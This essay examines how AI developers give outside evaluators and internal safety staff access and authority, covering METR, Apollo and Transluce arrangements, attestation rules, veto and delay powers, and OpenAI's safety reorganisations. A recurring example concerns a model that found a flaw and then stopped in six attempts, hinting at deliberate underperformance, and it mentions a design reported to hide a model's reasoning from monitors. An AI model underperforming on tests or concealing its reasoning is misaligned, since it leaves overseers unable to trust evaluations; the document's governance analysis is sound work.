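METR's first assessment covers OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. METR sets its own priorities within that run and the agreed access. It can sample checkpoints, records of the model's attempts at tasks, and monitoring records, so it can investigate surprising results within the run. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this is less than METR had proposed in October. The two have also agreed in outline on a second assessment, which would cover OpenAI's monitors.

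Goodfire will use interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Mother Jones found Goodfire's terms the vaguest of the four, and thezvi thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work for OpenAI. Neither ITPro nor Mother Jones gives an end date for Goodfire's or METR's work.

According to Von Arx, none of the four can read OpenAI's internal Slack, and only two seem to be allowed to talk to employees. The lack of Slack access is serious because it makes them less likely to discover things by accident. With access, an evaluator puzzled by the six transcripts could search for "stopped early" and find a monitoring engineer who had seen the same thing. In an interview, she would have to know whom to ask and what to ask about.

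### How the attestation rule works

Apollo can publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it in an attestation or Apollo has independent proof. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that her team stopped reading one type of alert in the spring because there were too many. Apollo can look for the unread alerts in the monitoring records. If it finds them, it can publish the finding without relying on her account.

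If the records do not show whether the engineer was right, Apollo can ask OpenAI for an attestation. Somebody at OpenAI then has to find the answer and agree on a wording. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

There is a good case for this rule. Engineers can be wrong about other teams' work, and a published rumour can do a lot of damage. Sutskever's memo about Altman included claims that Sutskever had never checked with the people involved, and a similar rule would have made him check them or leave them out. An attestation also commits the company, so if it turns out to be false, OpenAI cannot say that an engineer misspoke.

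But the engineer's statement changes as it is passed on. "We gave up on those alerts because nobody had time" could become "OpenAI revised its alert review procedure in April". The second sentence may be true, but it leaves out the lack of time, which suggests that other checks may have lapsed too. Doubts are even harder to pass on, because a company can hardly attest that some transcripts look odd to an experienced reader. If two of five evaluators distrust a test, OpenAI could attest to the disagreement, but it has little reason to.

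The rule may also make a report more reassuring than the conversations behind it. For example, employees might tell Apollo ten useful things that are reassuring and ten that are worrying, and Apollo might be able to prove four of each. If OpenAI attests to five of the six remaining reassuring statements but only two of the six worrying ones, Apollo can publish nine reassuring statements and six worrying ones. These numbers are invented, and OpenAI might be even-handed. Apollo's right to disclose refusals helps, because readers would know that five statements were missing, but they might not know whether those were reassuring or worrying.

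Employees may also say less if they know that Apollo could ask the company to confirm their remarks. When only a few people on the approved list work on a system, a request about that system may reveal who talked. Apollo can reduce this risk by treating a remark as a lead and asking for the relevant log instead of asking the company to confirm the remark. The rule allows this because it restricts only what Apollo can publish.

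A developer would be unwise to apply the same rule to what its own safety staff tell leadership. Executives need to hear doubts that no manager would sign, and can order a check if one seems important. Staff would only need to mark which statements they know first-hand, which they heard from someone else, and which they have tested.

### Altman's promise and Anthropic's programme

In September, Altman promised that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access". Tomek Korbak, one of the three researchers OpenAI dismissed, now calls that promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company wants to quietly walk back. Korbak is in a dispute with OpenAI, but the critics are right that the access falls short of the promise. Transluce, which agreed to OpenAI's terms, also says its access is not comparable to "employee-like" access.

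thezvi welcomes the assessments and the choice of assessors, but notes that OpenAI presented the agreements as meeting its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement that six technology companies signed in September, and did not mention Altman's pledge. Mother Jones argues that OpenAI would not have the final say over so much of a truly independent investigation. (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI over copyright, as it discloses.)

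OpenAI replied that there are no standards for embedded evaluations yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list and have a process for getting statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

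The lack of standards is only a partial excuse, because by mid-October METR had proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, and Anthropic had announced much broader terms. Ahmad's point is stronger. Many OpenAI employees probably cannot open training checkpoints, so an assessor who can has more technical access than they do, even if he has far less social access. A promise of "employee-like" access is therefore vague unless the company specifies which employees it means.

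Anthropic has given six METR staff company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equivalent to that of its own risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic also encourages employees to share information with the METR staff as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the company's aim as closing the gap between what evaluators understand about its systems and what it understands itself.

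Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR can publicly question those redactions without revealing what they cover. Accounts differ on how Anthropic restricts sensitive material, which includes customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture. NDTV reports that METR cannot see this material, while UA.News reports that Anthropic can remove it from publications.

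METR is so far the only evaluator with this much access. Anthropic is developing two lower tiers. Evaluators in the lowest, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, work on narrow questions and need permission to publish. Accenture's partnership is also at an early stage, but it could eventually involve much more access. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that Anthropic has said embedded evaluators should be able to "watch models take shape in training" and follow decisions about them.

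The table sets out the arrangements with the clearest published terms.

| | METR and Redwood at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI | Apollo at OpenAI | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People and time | Two people, three weeks | Six weeks | Six people, four months | Six people |
| Technical | Internal code | A few models, raw chain of thought, transcripts | Selected models, checkpoints, training data, monitoring systems | About the same as the risk assessment teams |
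| Documentary | Internal documentation | Selected tests and safety case documents | Evaluation results and records of training interventions | About the same as the risk assessment teams |
| Social | Some technical staff, with an escort on site | Approved researchers, no Slack | Approved employees, no Slack | Staff share as they would with colleagues |
| Publication | Broad summary | Own report, with nothing on internal-only models | Two reports, under the attestation rule | Own reports, with narrow redactions |

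Even very good access does not guarantee that the public learns much. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks studying how fast Anthropic's research was accelerating, and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative.

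Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He argued that publishing exactly what drives the acceleration would show other developers how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He also said this assessment was separate from the embedded programme, so it does not show how Anthropic will use its narrower redaction rights there. Cotra thinks the evidence itself should be public, because the science of losing control of AI is too young for people to rely on evaluators' private judgement.

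Other critics doubt that a handful of people can keep up with the material. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said that "employee-level access means employee-level volume", and that six people reading it all would have little time left for their own tests. His company works in AI security and may gain from such worries, but his point about the reading load is hard to dispute. A developer's own safety staff face the same difficulty if the company trains more models without adding to their number.

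### Reasons to limit access

The strongest reason to limit technical access is to prevent theft of the model's weights. If each person who can copy them has a one in a thousand chance per year of stealing them or losing a password to someone who does, the yearly risk of theft is about 2% with 20 such people and about 39% with 500. The true chances are unknown and surely differ between people, but the risk rises with the number who can copy the weights.

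Few safety staff need to copy anything, though. An evaluator can send tasks to a model on the company's servers and read its answers without being able to download it. Researchers who study a model's internals need closer access, but they can work on machines that log all activity and block outgoing files. A developer can therefore limit access to the weights to a small group and still let all its evaluators read the transcripts.

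Outside assessors give attackers another target. METR (2026) reported that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March and probed its systems in May. It believes they did not reach any sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security. Keeping assessors on company devices, as OpenAI did in the summer pilot, is a reasonable response to this risk.

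Trade secrets are harder to deal with, because the secret is sometimes what makes a model risky. Both companies worry that outsiders could carry designs to rivals. But if a new design hides some of a model's reasoning, as The Information claimed about Astra, people who check the model by reading its reasoning need to know. It could be enough to give them a statement of what the design does to the visible reasoning, and a test that confirms it, without sharing the design itself.

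Employees already sign confidentiality agreements and do not publish their reports, so trade secrets are a weaker reason for keeping information from them than from assessors. A company may still divide information among its staff without having anything to hide. METR does this too. METR (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, and at the strictest, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, which they discuss by codename. When information is divided this way, people with related evidence may never meet, so someone has to be allowed to know what each group knows.

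Privacy mostly concerns users' conversations and records about employees. Monitoring engineers have to read some conversations to find misuse, but an evaluator can often work with examples without names. Incident records can describe what went wrong without saying which engineer made the mistake. Staff may write more honest records if they know that colleagues will use them to understand the cause rather than to assign blame.

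In meetings, people speak less freely when someone is there to check their work, and they may move the real discussion to private messages if that person's presence becomes a nuisance. This is a stronger argument against including outsiders who publish than against including safety staff whom the others know from weekly meetings. Safety staff need to be there when colleagues discuss the evidence for a training or release decision, but not when they discuss unrelated matters such as salaries.

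Clear limits protect safety staff too, as the dispute over Jasmine Wang's access to an executive's e-mail suggests. If a company does not write down what staff may read, cautious employees will avoid anything they are unsure about, and others may get into trouble out of curiosity.

If a developer refuses its safety staff something, it could borrow from Transluce's agreement. The paper that goes to executives before a release would list what the evaluators asked to see, what the company refused, and how much this weakens their conclusions, so that executives know what to ask for. For example, an evaluator could write that the model succeeded in 12% of attempts, but that she did not get the training data she had requested to find out why the model stopped in six attempts.

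## What safety staff should be able to decide

An executive may read that the company refused to give an evaluator the training data and still want to release the model. Whether the evaluator can do anything about it depends on the powers the company has given her. If she can only write up her doubts, the executive decides how much they matter.

### A scale of powers

Arguments about the authority of safety staff usually focus on whether they should have a veto, but they could also have one of several weaker powers. In the table, the evaluator is still worried about the six attempts in which the model found a flaw and then stopped.

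| Power | Example | What leadership can still do |
|---|---|---|
| To be informed | She learns on Monday that the release is on Friday | Release the model without hearing from her |
| To advise | She recommends repeating the six attempts first | Ignore the recommendation |
| To demand a written answer | An executive has to write down why the attempts do not need repeating | Give a poor reason and go ahead |
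| To escalate past a manager | Her manager says no, and she takes the question to the safety committee | Agree with the manager |
| To delay | She holds the release for five working days and repeats the attempts | Release the model when the time is up |
| To veto | She blocks the release until she is satisfied | Nothing, unless someone has the right to overrule her |

Only the last two of the six powers stop the schedule. During *Columbia*'s last flight, the engineers who wanted pictures of the wing could only advise. A right to a written answer would not have got them the pictures, but it would have made managers put in writing that the engineers had to prove the danger without the pictures.

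Strong powers are of little use to safety staff who lack the weaker ones. A safety lead cannot veto a release she has not heard of, and the joint safety board of OpenAI and Microsoft could not review a GPT-4 test in India that went ahead without its approval. A right to delay a release is also of little use if she has no computing time to repeat the tests.

### Formal and real authority

Economists distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, actual control over the decision. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) gives the example of a large company. Shareholders have limited control over the directors, top executives may dominate the directors, and the executives often approve whatever the divisions propose. At each level someone has the right to say no but rarely uses it, because the people below know more.

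Safety staff can have real authority without a formal right to decide. OpenAI's leadership made the decision in September 2026 not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, but it did so because of concerns the company's researchers had raised. The two employees who had e-mailed executives about monitoring some months earlier had neither formal nor real authority, and the schedule did not change.

People can also have the right to decide without having any control. A committee that must approve every release, but receives a hundred-page paper the night before, will nearly always approve. Aghion and Tirole mention outside members of a thesis jury, who usually have to accept the thesis if they take no interest in it until the finished document arrives. This is a reason for safety staff to want a say during training, when there is still time to change something.

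### When an executive gains by giving up a decision

Aghion and Tirole's model shows when a boss does better by letting a subordinate decide. In this version, the boss is an executive and the subordinate is a safety lead. They have to choose a plan for releasing an AI model, which sets the date, the safeguards and the first users. Some plans are bad, and at first nobody can tell which.

The executive has probability *E* of finding out what every plan is worth, and the safety lead has probability *e*. The executive's best plan is worth *B* to him. The lead may prefer a different plan, perhaps with a later date, which is worth *aB* to the executive on average. The number *a*, between 0 and 1, measures how well her choices suit him.

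If the executive keeps the decision, he chooses his best plan when he knows the plans. If only the lead knows them, he accepts her proposal, since he might pick something worse on his own. His expected value is EB + (1 − E)eaB. If the lead has the decision, she chooses her own favourite when she knows the plans and accepts his suggestion when only he knows them. His expected value is then eaB + (1 − e)EB.

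Let *E* = 0.2, *e* = 0.7, *a* = 0.8 and *B* = 100. The executive is busy with other things, so he is much less likely than the lead to understand the plans.

| Who knows the plans | How often | Value if the executive decides | Value if the lead decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 14% | 100 | 80 |
| Only the executive | 6% | 100 | 100 |
| Only the lead | 56% | 80 | 80 |
| Neither | 24% | 0 | 0 |
| Expected value | | 64.8 | 62 |

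The executive does slightly better by keeping the formal right to decide. That right makes a difference only when both the executive and the safety lead know the plans, because otherwise whoever knows them gets their way. Even when the executive holds the right, the lead has real authority 56% of the time.

The table assumes that the lead works equally hard in both cases. But if the executive can overrule her, some of her work is wasted, and she has less reason to do it. If making the decision herself leads her to investigate more thoroughly, so that *e* rises to 0.8, delegation is worth 68, compared with 64.8 without it. Delegation breaks even at an *e* of just under 0.75, so a small increase in effort is enough.

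The executive would probably also pay less attention to a decision that was no longer his. If *E* fell to 0.1 while *e* rose to 0.8, delegation would still be worth 66. Delegating would leave him worse off only if *E* fell below 0.04, and the full model also includes the time he saves as a benefit.

In the model, a boss who already knows the subject well has more reason to keep the decision. Executives tend to know more than safety staff about customers and money, and less about whether anyone tried hard enough to draw out a dangerous ability. A company could therefore split the release decision, with the safety lead deciding whether the testing was good enough and the executive deciding whether to release an adequately tested model.

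#### What people tell a boss who can overrule them

The same model has a result relevant to informal channels. Suppose the safety lead knows something early on that would make it easier for the executive to investigate the plans himself. Telling him helps her if he then finds a plan they both like, but hurts her if he would otherwise have stayed ignorant and accepted hers.

In the model, she tells him only if the benefit she would get from his favourite plan, as a share of what she would get from her own, exceeds *e*, her chance of knowing the plans. If *e* is 0.7 and his plan would give her only 60% of what hers would, she keeps quiet. If the decision were hers, she could tell him safely, because he could not use the information to overrule her.

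An executive who wants to hear early doubts may therefore hear more of them by letting safety staff make some decisions than by holding open hours. Delegating can have the opposite effect when the executive and the safety lead want nearly the same thing and passing on information takes effort, because a lead who knows the answer and can act on it may not bother to explain it.

#### Hurry and overload

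Subordinates can gain real authority without any change in the rules. A boss with too many subordinates cannot look into each proposal, so he approves more of them. He also checks less when the decision is urgent. In the version of Aghion and Tirole's model with a time limit, the boss investigates only briefly if the limit is short enough.

At an AI developer, the proposal on the executive's desk usually comes from the people who want to ship the model, so a tight schedule gives real authority to them rather than to safety staff. The safety lead has to get the executive to stop and examine the proposal, which is hardest when the executive is busy and the launch is close.

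### Where the model fits badly

In Aghion and Tirole's model, if nobody knows what the possible projects would yield, no project is chosen and the payoff is zero. But at an AI developer with a launch date, the release goes ahead even when nobody knows what its effects will be.

Suppose that releasing a model nobody understands loses the company 50 points on average, because a few such releases go very badly. When the executive decides and *e* is 0.7, the company releases such a model 24% of the time, which lowers the expected value from 64.8 to 52.8. When the lead decides and *e* is 0.8, it does so 16% of the time, and the expected value falls from 68 to 60. The advantage of delegation therefore grows from 3.2 points to 7.2.

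But what happens when nobody acts can matter more than who has the right to act. If the company made a rule that no model is released until someone has understood the results, the executive would keep the decision and the value would return to 64.8, more than the 60 from delegation alone. With these numbers, the rule is better than delegation whenever a blind release loses more than 20 points.

This discussion slightly understates the rule's drawbacks, because a competitor may launch first or customers may leave while the developer waits. A power to delay is a more limited version of the rule that reduces these risks, since it makes waiting the default for only a few days.

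The model also measures everything by its value to the boss. If an attack with a released AI model would mostly harm strangers, the executive's *B* may leave out most of that harm. The formula would then treat a safety lead with a low *a* the same way whether she is wasting the company's money or counting losses that the executive ignores.

A veto also gives the lead less power than the right to decide described in the model, because she cannot choose a release plan herself. She can only refuse plans until someone offers her a better one.

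Finally, some safety work does not involve searching for a good plan. Aghion and Tirole contrast their model with cases like tax inspection, where both sides know in advance what counts as wrong and closer checking makes people behave better. Checking whether a team ran the tests that the safety framework requires is a similar case. An executive can do this strictly without discouraging anyone's initiative, so a company can set firm rules here and still leave evaluators free to investigate what puzzles them.

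### Who holds which power now

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has mostly advisory power, and leadership can overrule it. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the group reviews one report on a model's capabilities and another on its safeguards, judges how much risk remains, and advises whether the model is safe enough to release.

The group does have one formal right earlier in the process, which is to approve OpenAI's threat models. These are written accounts of how a model's abilities could lead to severe harm, and OpenAI derives its thresholds from them. Approving them gives the group some influence over every later release, because a danger left out of the threat models has no threshold. But an ordinary evaluator is not a member of the group and can at most submit a paper to it.

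Anthropic gives more power to one person. If the Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive must both agree to a release, the officer has a veto on paper. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust have a veto only when they must also approve the Risk Report. Since April 2026, the Trust has been able to request an outside review of a Risk Report, and it approves Anthropic's choice of reviewers. These newer rights let the trustees check what management tells them, but not block a release.

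Under the February 2025 version of its framework, Google DeepMind's review councils could approve response plans rather than only advise on them, but this did not necessarily give them the right to block a release.

Microsoft, Meta and xAI have published conditions for halting a release. As of December 2025, Microsoft and Meta had also published conditions for halting development, but xAI had not, according to METR's comparison. Meta's framework commits it to stop development if a model reaches the critical threshold and Meta cannot reduce the risk. This commitment binds the company, but an evaluator at Meta who thinks a model has reached the threshold still needs someone with authority to agree.

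How a framework defines its thresholds affects who has real authority. Microsoft rates a model's dangerous capabilities as low, medium, high or critical using qualitative thresholds, which it defends as more flexible. Much depends on the judgement of whoever gives the rating, even if an executive signs the release. xAI relies more on numbers, which leave less room for judgement. But its framework describes thresholds and procedures that the company "may utilize", so someone there can also decide not to use them.

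#### Whether anyone has the job of challenging management

Stelling and colleagues published an assessment of twelve frameworks in December 2025. They looked for an executive risk officer, the person best placed to challenge other executives. The median score on this measure was 0%. Anthropic got 75%, and Microsoft, G42 and Cohere each got 25% for mentioning a related role without describing it in detail. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI received no credit for such a role. Seven of the twelve frameworks scored zero for involving internal auditors.

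A company can score badly here even if its chief executive always listens to the safety lead, because a role that exists only by custom is easy to abolish, and a new chief executive may not know it existed.

The frameworks also give leadership considerable discretion over the decisions where a challenge would matter most. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for serious steps like pausing development, which gives a safety lead little basis for arguing that the framework requires a pause.

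Known methods could fix much of this weakness. If one company adopted the best governance practice from each of the twelve, it would score 75%, against a median of 20%. That gap was wider than for any other part of the frameworks. Stelling and colleagues suggest that governance can borrow from older industries, whereas methods for analysing the risks of advanced AI may still need to be invented. A company can already specify in writing who can delay a release.

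#### What Commitment 8 asks

Commitment 8 of the European Union's Code of Practice requires companies to allow open challenge, keep risk staff independent, and give risk management enough resources, as Kodama and Chen note. On the scale above, these duties protect the power to advise and help with escalation, but none gives safety staff a right to delay or block a release.

Another part of the code is more useful to someone who wants a delay. It says evaluators should have adequate time with a model before its release and recommends at least twenty business days. An evaluator whose schedule gives her six days can point to that figure instead of arguing from her own unease. It is only a recommendation, and leadership could answer that the new model differs little from the last one, but she could ask for more time without having to prove that the model is dangerous.

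California law strengthens any powers that a large developer's framework gives to safety staff, because the state can fine the developer for not following its own framework. If a framework let the safety lead hold a release for five days, an executive who ignored the hold would put the company in breach of the law. The risk of a fine may also lead companies to leave such powers out of their frameworks.

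### How advisers gain influence

Since most safety staff can only advise, it matters how advisers gain influence. In *How do risk managers become influential?*, Hall, Mikes and Millo (2015) followed risk managers at two British banks for five years. They studied how the risk managers built personal connections with decision makers and how they made, adopted and altered tools, which the researchers call toolmaking. The study describes experts inside a company as competing for managers' attention. Earlier research had mostly explained experts' success by their formal position or their contacts, and this study adds toolmaking as another explanation.

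A tool here can be software, a process or a practice, as long as it brings the expert's knowledge into other people's decisions. CBS News' *How Box-Tickers Can Become C-Level Strategists* describes a related paper about a risk manager at an unnamed British bank. She started out checking that people had followed the rules and gained a say in strategy over about ten years. At one important point she sent 10,000 booklets around the bank that presented her department's view of risk as a view for the whole organisation.

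A safety team could do something similar with a one-page summary for every release, giving the score against each threshold, how hard the evaluators tried to draw out the ability being tested, and their main doubt. If executives got used to asking for the page, they would hold up a meeting when it was missing, which would give the team a small power to delay that no framework mentions.

Tools can also reduce their makers' influence. Once a product manager can fill in the page without help, executives may stop inviting the evaluator who would have noticed odd numbers. At the bank in Argentina, distant approvers gave little weight to subjective scores, even on a standard scale. An evaluator probably needs both the page and an executive who knows her well enough to ask about it.

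A close study of two banks can show how influence develops, but not how often it does or whether it led the banks to take better risks. Influence that takes ten years to develop also comes too late for a safety lead who joined in spring and needs to stop a release this autumn, which is one reason to give her a formal power now.

### The argument over a veto

Supporters of a safety staff veto say that it makes warnings credible. An executive can ignore an adviser's warning, but if the release needs the safety lead's signature, the team that wants to ship has to convince her, and the easiest way may be to run the test she asked for. Aghion and Tirole's model suggests that she would also investigate more thoroughly, because her findings would affect the decision.

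A veto also makes clear who was responsible for stopping a bad release. When safety staff only advise, an evaluator can say afterwards that she gave a warning, the committee can say that it made a recommendation, and the executive can say that nobody told him how serious the problem was. All three may be telling the truth. If a named officer signed off on the release, the directors know whom to ask about it.

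A committee gives less clarity. In one version of the model, several bosses share the benefit of checking a proposal, so each has less reason to do the work, and ten reviewers may together check less than one would alone. Ten can check more than one if each can easily do a little checking but none can do much more, so the result depends on the kind of work. Ten people can easily divide up the reading of a summary, but probably not the work of understanding why a model stopped in six attempts.

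Critics expect the holder of a veto to be too cautious. Suppose the company gains 10 points from a release that goes well and loses 100 from a disaster. It should release the model if the risk of disaster is below about 9%. But the veto holder gets little credit for a good launch, say 2 points, and loses 100 points in a disaster because she takes the full blame. She will therefore block any release with a risk above about 2%, including those between 2% and 9% that the company should make.

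Whether she is wrong depends on whose losses count. If a disaster would also hurt people outside the company, bringing the total damage to 1,000 points, the release would be worthwhile only at a risk below about 1%. Her 2% is then closer to the right answer than the company's 9%, although she got there by worrying about her job. If the public also stood to gain a great deal from the model, the acceptable risk would rise, and she might be too cautious for the public as well as for the company.

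Other people may also become less careful because there is a safety lead. Suppose the product team catches 80% of serious problems, and the safety lead catches 80% of those that remain. Then 4% get through. If the team relaxes because checking is now her job, and catches only half, 10% get through even though she works as well as before. Executives can also shift blame to her by sending her a release they have doubts about and treating her signature as settling those doubts.

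Someone who can veto a launch worth billions of dollars will come under pressure from everyone who wants it to happen, including friends and probably the person who appointed her. She may save her veto for the worst cases and let less serious ones pass, leaving her with much less authority in practice than on paper. To an outsider, three years without a veto could mean either that every release was safe or that she had given up.

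A veto can also reduce what its holder learns, a drawback that people arguing about vetoes tend to overlook. Aghion and Tirole's result about communication applies to the holder too, because she can now overrule the engineers who build the model. If they want to ship and expect her to block them, they have a reason not to mention an odd transcript. Embedded safety staff hear about such things partly because their colleagues do not see them as a threat to the launch date. If a company gave each of them a veto, they might hear much less. The company would do better to give the veto to someone outside the team and let the embedded staff pass on what they learn.

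#### A veto that someone can overrule

Aghion and Tirole describe an arrangement between keeping a decision and delegating it, which they call contingent delegation. The subordinate can act without permission. The boss can reverse the decision afterwards, but doing so places a burden on him, so he does it only when a lot is at stake. At an AI developer, the safety lead could stop a release, and the chief executive could restart it if he gave the independent directors a signed statement of his reasons.

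Letting the chief executive overrule the safety lead meets several of the objections. An over-cautious lead cannot hold up the company for long. If the chief executive overrules her, the release is plainly his decision, so he cannot shift responsibility to her. She is also under less pressure, because a chief executive who disagrees with her can overrule her instead of replacing her.

But even if overruling her would take up the chief executive's time and embarrass him, he will do it whenever the release is worth more to him than avoiding that trouble, however dangerous the release is. The most valuable releases are likely to include the most capable models, where a mistake could do the most harm, so he would respect her judgement on minor products but overrule her on the next flagship.

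In a few cases, the chief executive alone should not be able to overrule the safety lead. Two are fairly easy to define. In one, the model has reached a threshold in the safety framework without the safeguards required at that level. In the other, the company has not run the tests it promised in the framework. In both, the lead would be enforcing a rule that leadership had already accepted, and only the board could lift her veto. Others can check whether she is right, which makes it harder for her to be overcautious or for anyone to pressure her.

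The evaluator's feeling about six transcripts fits neither case. It should not be enough to block a release indefinitely, but it justifies a five-day delay so she can repeat the attempts with different instructions. If the model then succeeds in 25% of attempts instead of 12%, it exceeds the framework's 20% threshold, and the safety lead can refuse to sign until the stronger safeguards are working.

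## Where safety staff sit in the organisation

Safety staff have structural independence when the people who run a project do not manage, pay or assess those who check it. A safety lead can more easily refuse to sign a release if the executive who wants it has no say over her bonus. Critics of independent units say that outsiders hear about problems late. Others object to embedding safety staff in project teams, because people are less candid when they have to go on working with the colleagues they criticise. If both objections are right, a company has to decide which problem it would rather accept, or find an arrangement that reduces both.

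### Three placements

A developer can put its safety staff in a separate unit that reports to the chief executive or the board, or inside the research and product teams. It can also have them work in a research or product team every day while a safety manager outside the team directs and assesses them.

If the evaluator from the earlier example works in a separate unit, she receives a finished model and runs her 400 attempts. She may not know that researchers changed the training data last month in a way that could explain why the model stopped in six of them. But she can tell the product lead that his testing plan is poor without risking her pay. Contradicting the chief executive is still risky if the head of her unit reports to him. A head who reports to the board has more protection, but directors meet only occasionally, and management usually proposes the unit's budget.

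If the evaluator is embedded, she may hear about the change in training data on the day it happens and repeat the attempts that afternoon. A sensible manager fixes many such problems without involving an executive, and most should be resolved this way. Her position is harder when a fix would delay the launch, because she has to contradict the manager who writes her appraisal and whose bonus may depend on the launch date.

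In the split placement, a safety employee works with the product team but reports to a manager outside it. She hears what the team hears, and the product lead cannot mark her down for delaying him. However, her own manager rarely sees her at work, and if he asks the product lead how she is doing, the lead's annoyance still affects her appraisal. He would do better to read some of her transcripts and reports himself and to ask several of her colleagues.

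| Placement | What she learns early | Whom she can contradict safely | Who sets her pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate unit under the chief executive | What teams hand over or remember to mention | Research and product leads | The head of the unit, within limits the chief executive sets |
| Separate unit under the board | The same, perhaps less if teams treat the unit as an inspectorate | Leads and, through the head of the unit, the chief executive | The head of the unit, whose own pay the directors set |
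| Inside a team | Changes of plan, failed runs, colleagues' doubts | Colleagues, and a manager who welcomes it | The manager of the project she checks |
| Split | Most of what the team knows | The project's manager, if he has no say in her appraisal | A safety manager outside the team |

Safety staff have a financial interest in the company's share price wherever they sit in the organisation. OpenAI is preparing for a stock market listing that could value it at around $1 trillion, according to CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*. An evaluator who owns shares may lose money if a flagship release is delayed. She would also lose money in a disaster, but a delay is much more likely.

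### OpenAI's earlier safety teams

OpenAI has tried several arrangements for its safety staff. Its Superalignment team, which worked on how to build smarter-than-human AI safely, closed in May 2024 when its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left. The newsletter Obsolete, which traced these changes in April 2025, cites a Fortune report that the team never got the computing power OpenAI had promised it. The AGI Readiness team closed later in 2024. That August, as researchers were leaving, OpenAI told Fortune (2024) that it was proud of its safety record and that rigorous debate about AI risks was "crucial".

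Early in 2026 OpenAI also closed its mission alignment team and moved its seven members to other teams, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. The team existed to promote the company's mission, so its closure is weaker evidence of how OpenAI checks its models.

OpenAI has reorganised its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, more than once. It moved the team's first head, Aleksander Mądry, to other work in July 2024. His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, stepped down in spring 2025 to become an intern on a healthcare project. A spokesperson then told Obsolete that several teams now shared the preparedness work, while the Safety Advisory Group handled all the governance. In February 2026 Dylan Scandinaro joined from Anthropic as the team's new head. By August he no longer had the job, and OpenAI had again divided the work by subject.

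A former senior employee told Obsolete that Mądry had at one point been the only person in a safety role "who was empowered at all". Another former employee complained that safety procedures were so compartmentalised that "I could never really tell what we had promised". Both spoke anonymously after leaving, and neither described the company as it is now. The first complaint suggests that a separate safety team can still depend on one person's standing with leadership, and the second that staff may not know who is responsible for a promise when several teams share the work.

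### The merger of July 2026

Wired reported on 10 July 2026 that OpenAI was merging its safety and research organisations and that Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was leaving. Heidecke had joined in 2021 as an AI safety analyst and became head in 2024, when Lilian Weng left. His responsibilities included alignment and the tests for dangerous capabilities (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*).

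Mark Chen, the chief research officer, announced the new reporting line in a memo to staff. The safety teams would report to Mia Glaese. She had been a vice president of research and head of alignment, and became vice president of research and safety. Saachi Jain, who had led safety teams at the company, became interim head of safety systems under Glaese.

Chen gave speed as the reason, writing that OpenAI was training models "at a much faster cadence" and that release cycles had shortened greatly, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026). As a result, the company had "bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before". In a statement to Wired, he said integration would give safety work an earlier and more direct role in decisions about models, products and launches.

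The argument for embedding safety staff in development teams has some force. If a separate unit needs ten days to get a new model running in its test environment, that takes up a ninth of a 90-day release cycle but a third of a 30-day one. Embedded staff would lose fewer days because they have worked with the model all along. They could also object to a training plan before the company had spent millions of dollars on it, when researchers are much more willing to change their minds.

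But shorter cycles also bring more conflicts between safety and the schedule, which is when independence helps. If a researcher wants to continue a training run and an evaluator wants to stop it, the disagreement now reaches Glaese, who is responsible for both kinds of work. Her background is in alignment, so she may well side with the evaluator. She may also settle the disagreement so smoothly that nobody above her hears about it.

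The change may be smaller than the headlines suggested. By Stan's count, it was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research lead. It also came before the attack on Hugging Face became public, so it was not a response to the attack.

Many of the senior people whom safety staff knew at OpenAI left at about the same time. Sandhini Agarwal, who chaired the Safety Advisory Group in 2025, left in July 2026. Joshua Achiam, the chief futurist and former head of mission alignment, and Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, had left by mid-August, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026). One of its sources described the wider departures of senior executives as a long-overdue clearing out of underperformers. Even if that is fair, an evaluator who had relied on these people's trust had to earn it again from their successors.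 The same article cites a Wired report that the teams aligning OpenAI's most powerful models were going through a messy reorganisation.

### The dispute over the preparedness team

In August, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July and moved responsibility for biological risks, cyber risks and other areas to senior staff in existing teams. The newspaper said the company described this as streamlining ahead of its stock market listing. According to CTech, Greg Brockman gave a different reason. He said better technology required "more robust" safeguards and the restructuring would integrate research, safety, security and model development more deeply.

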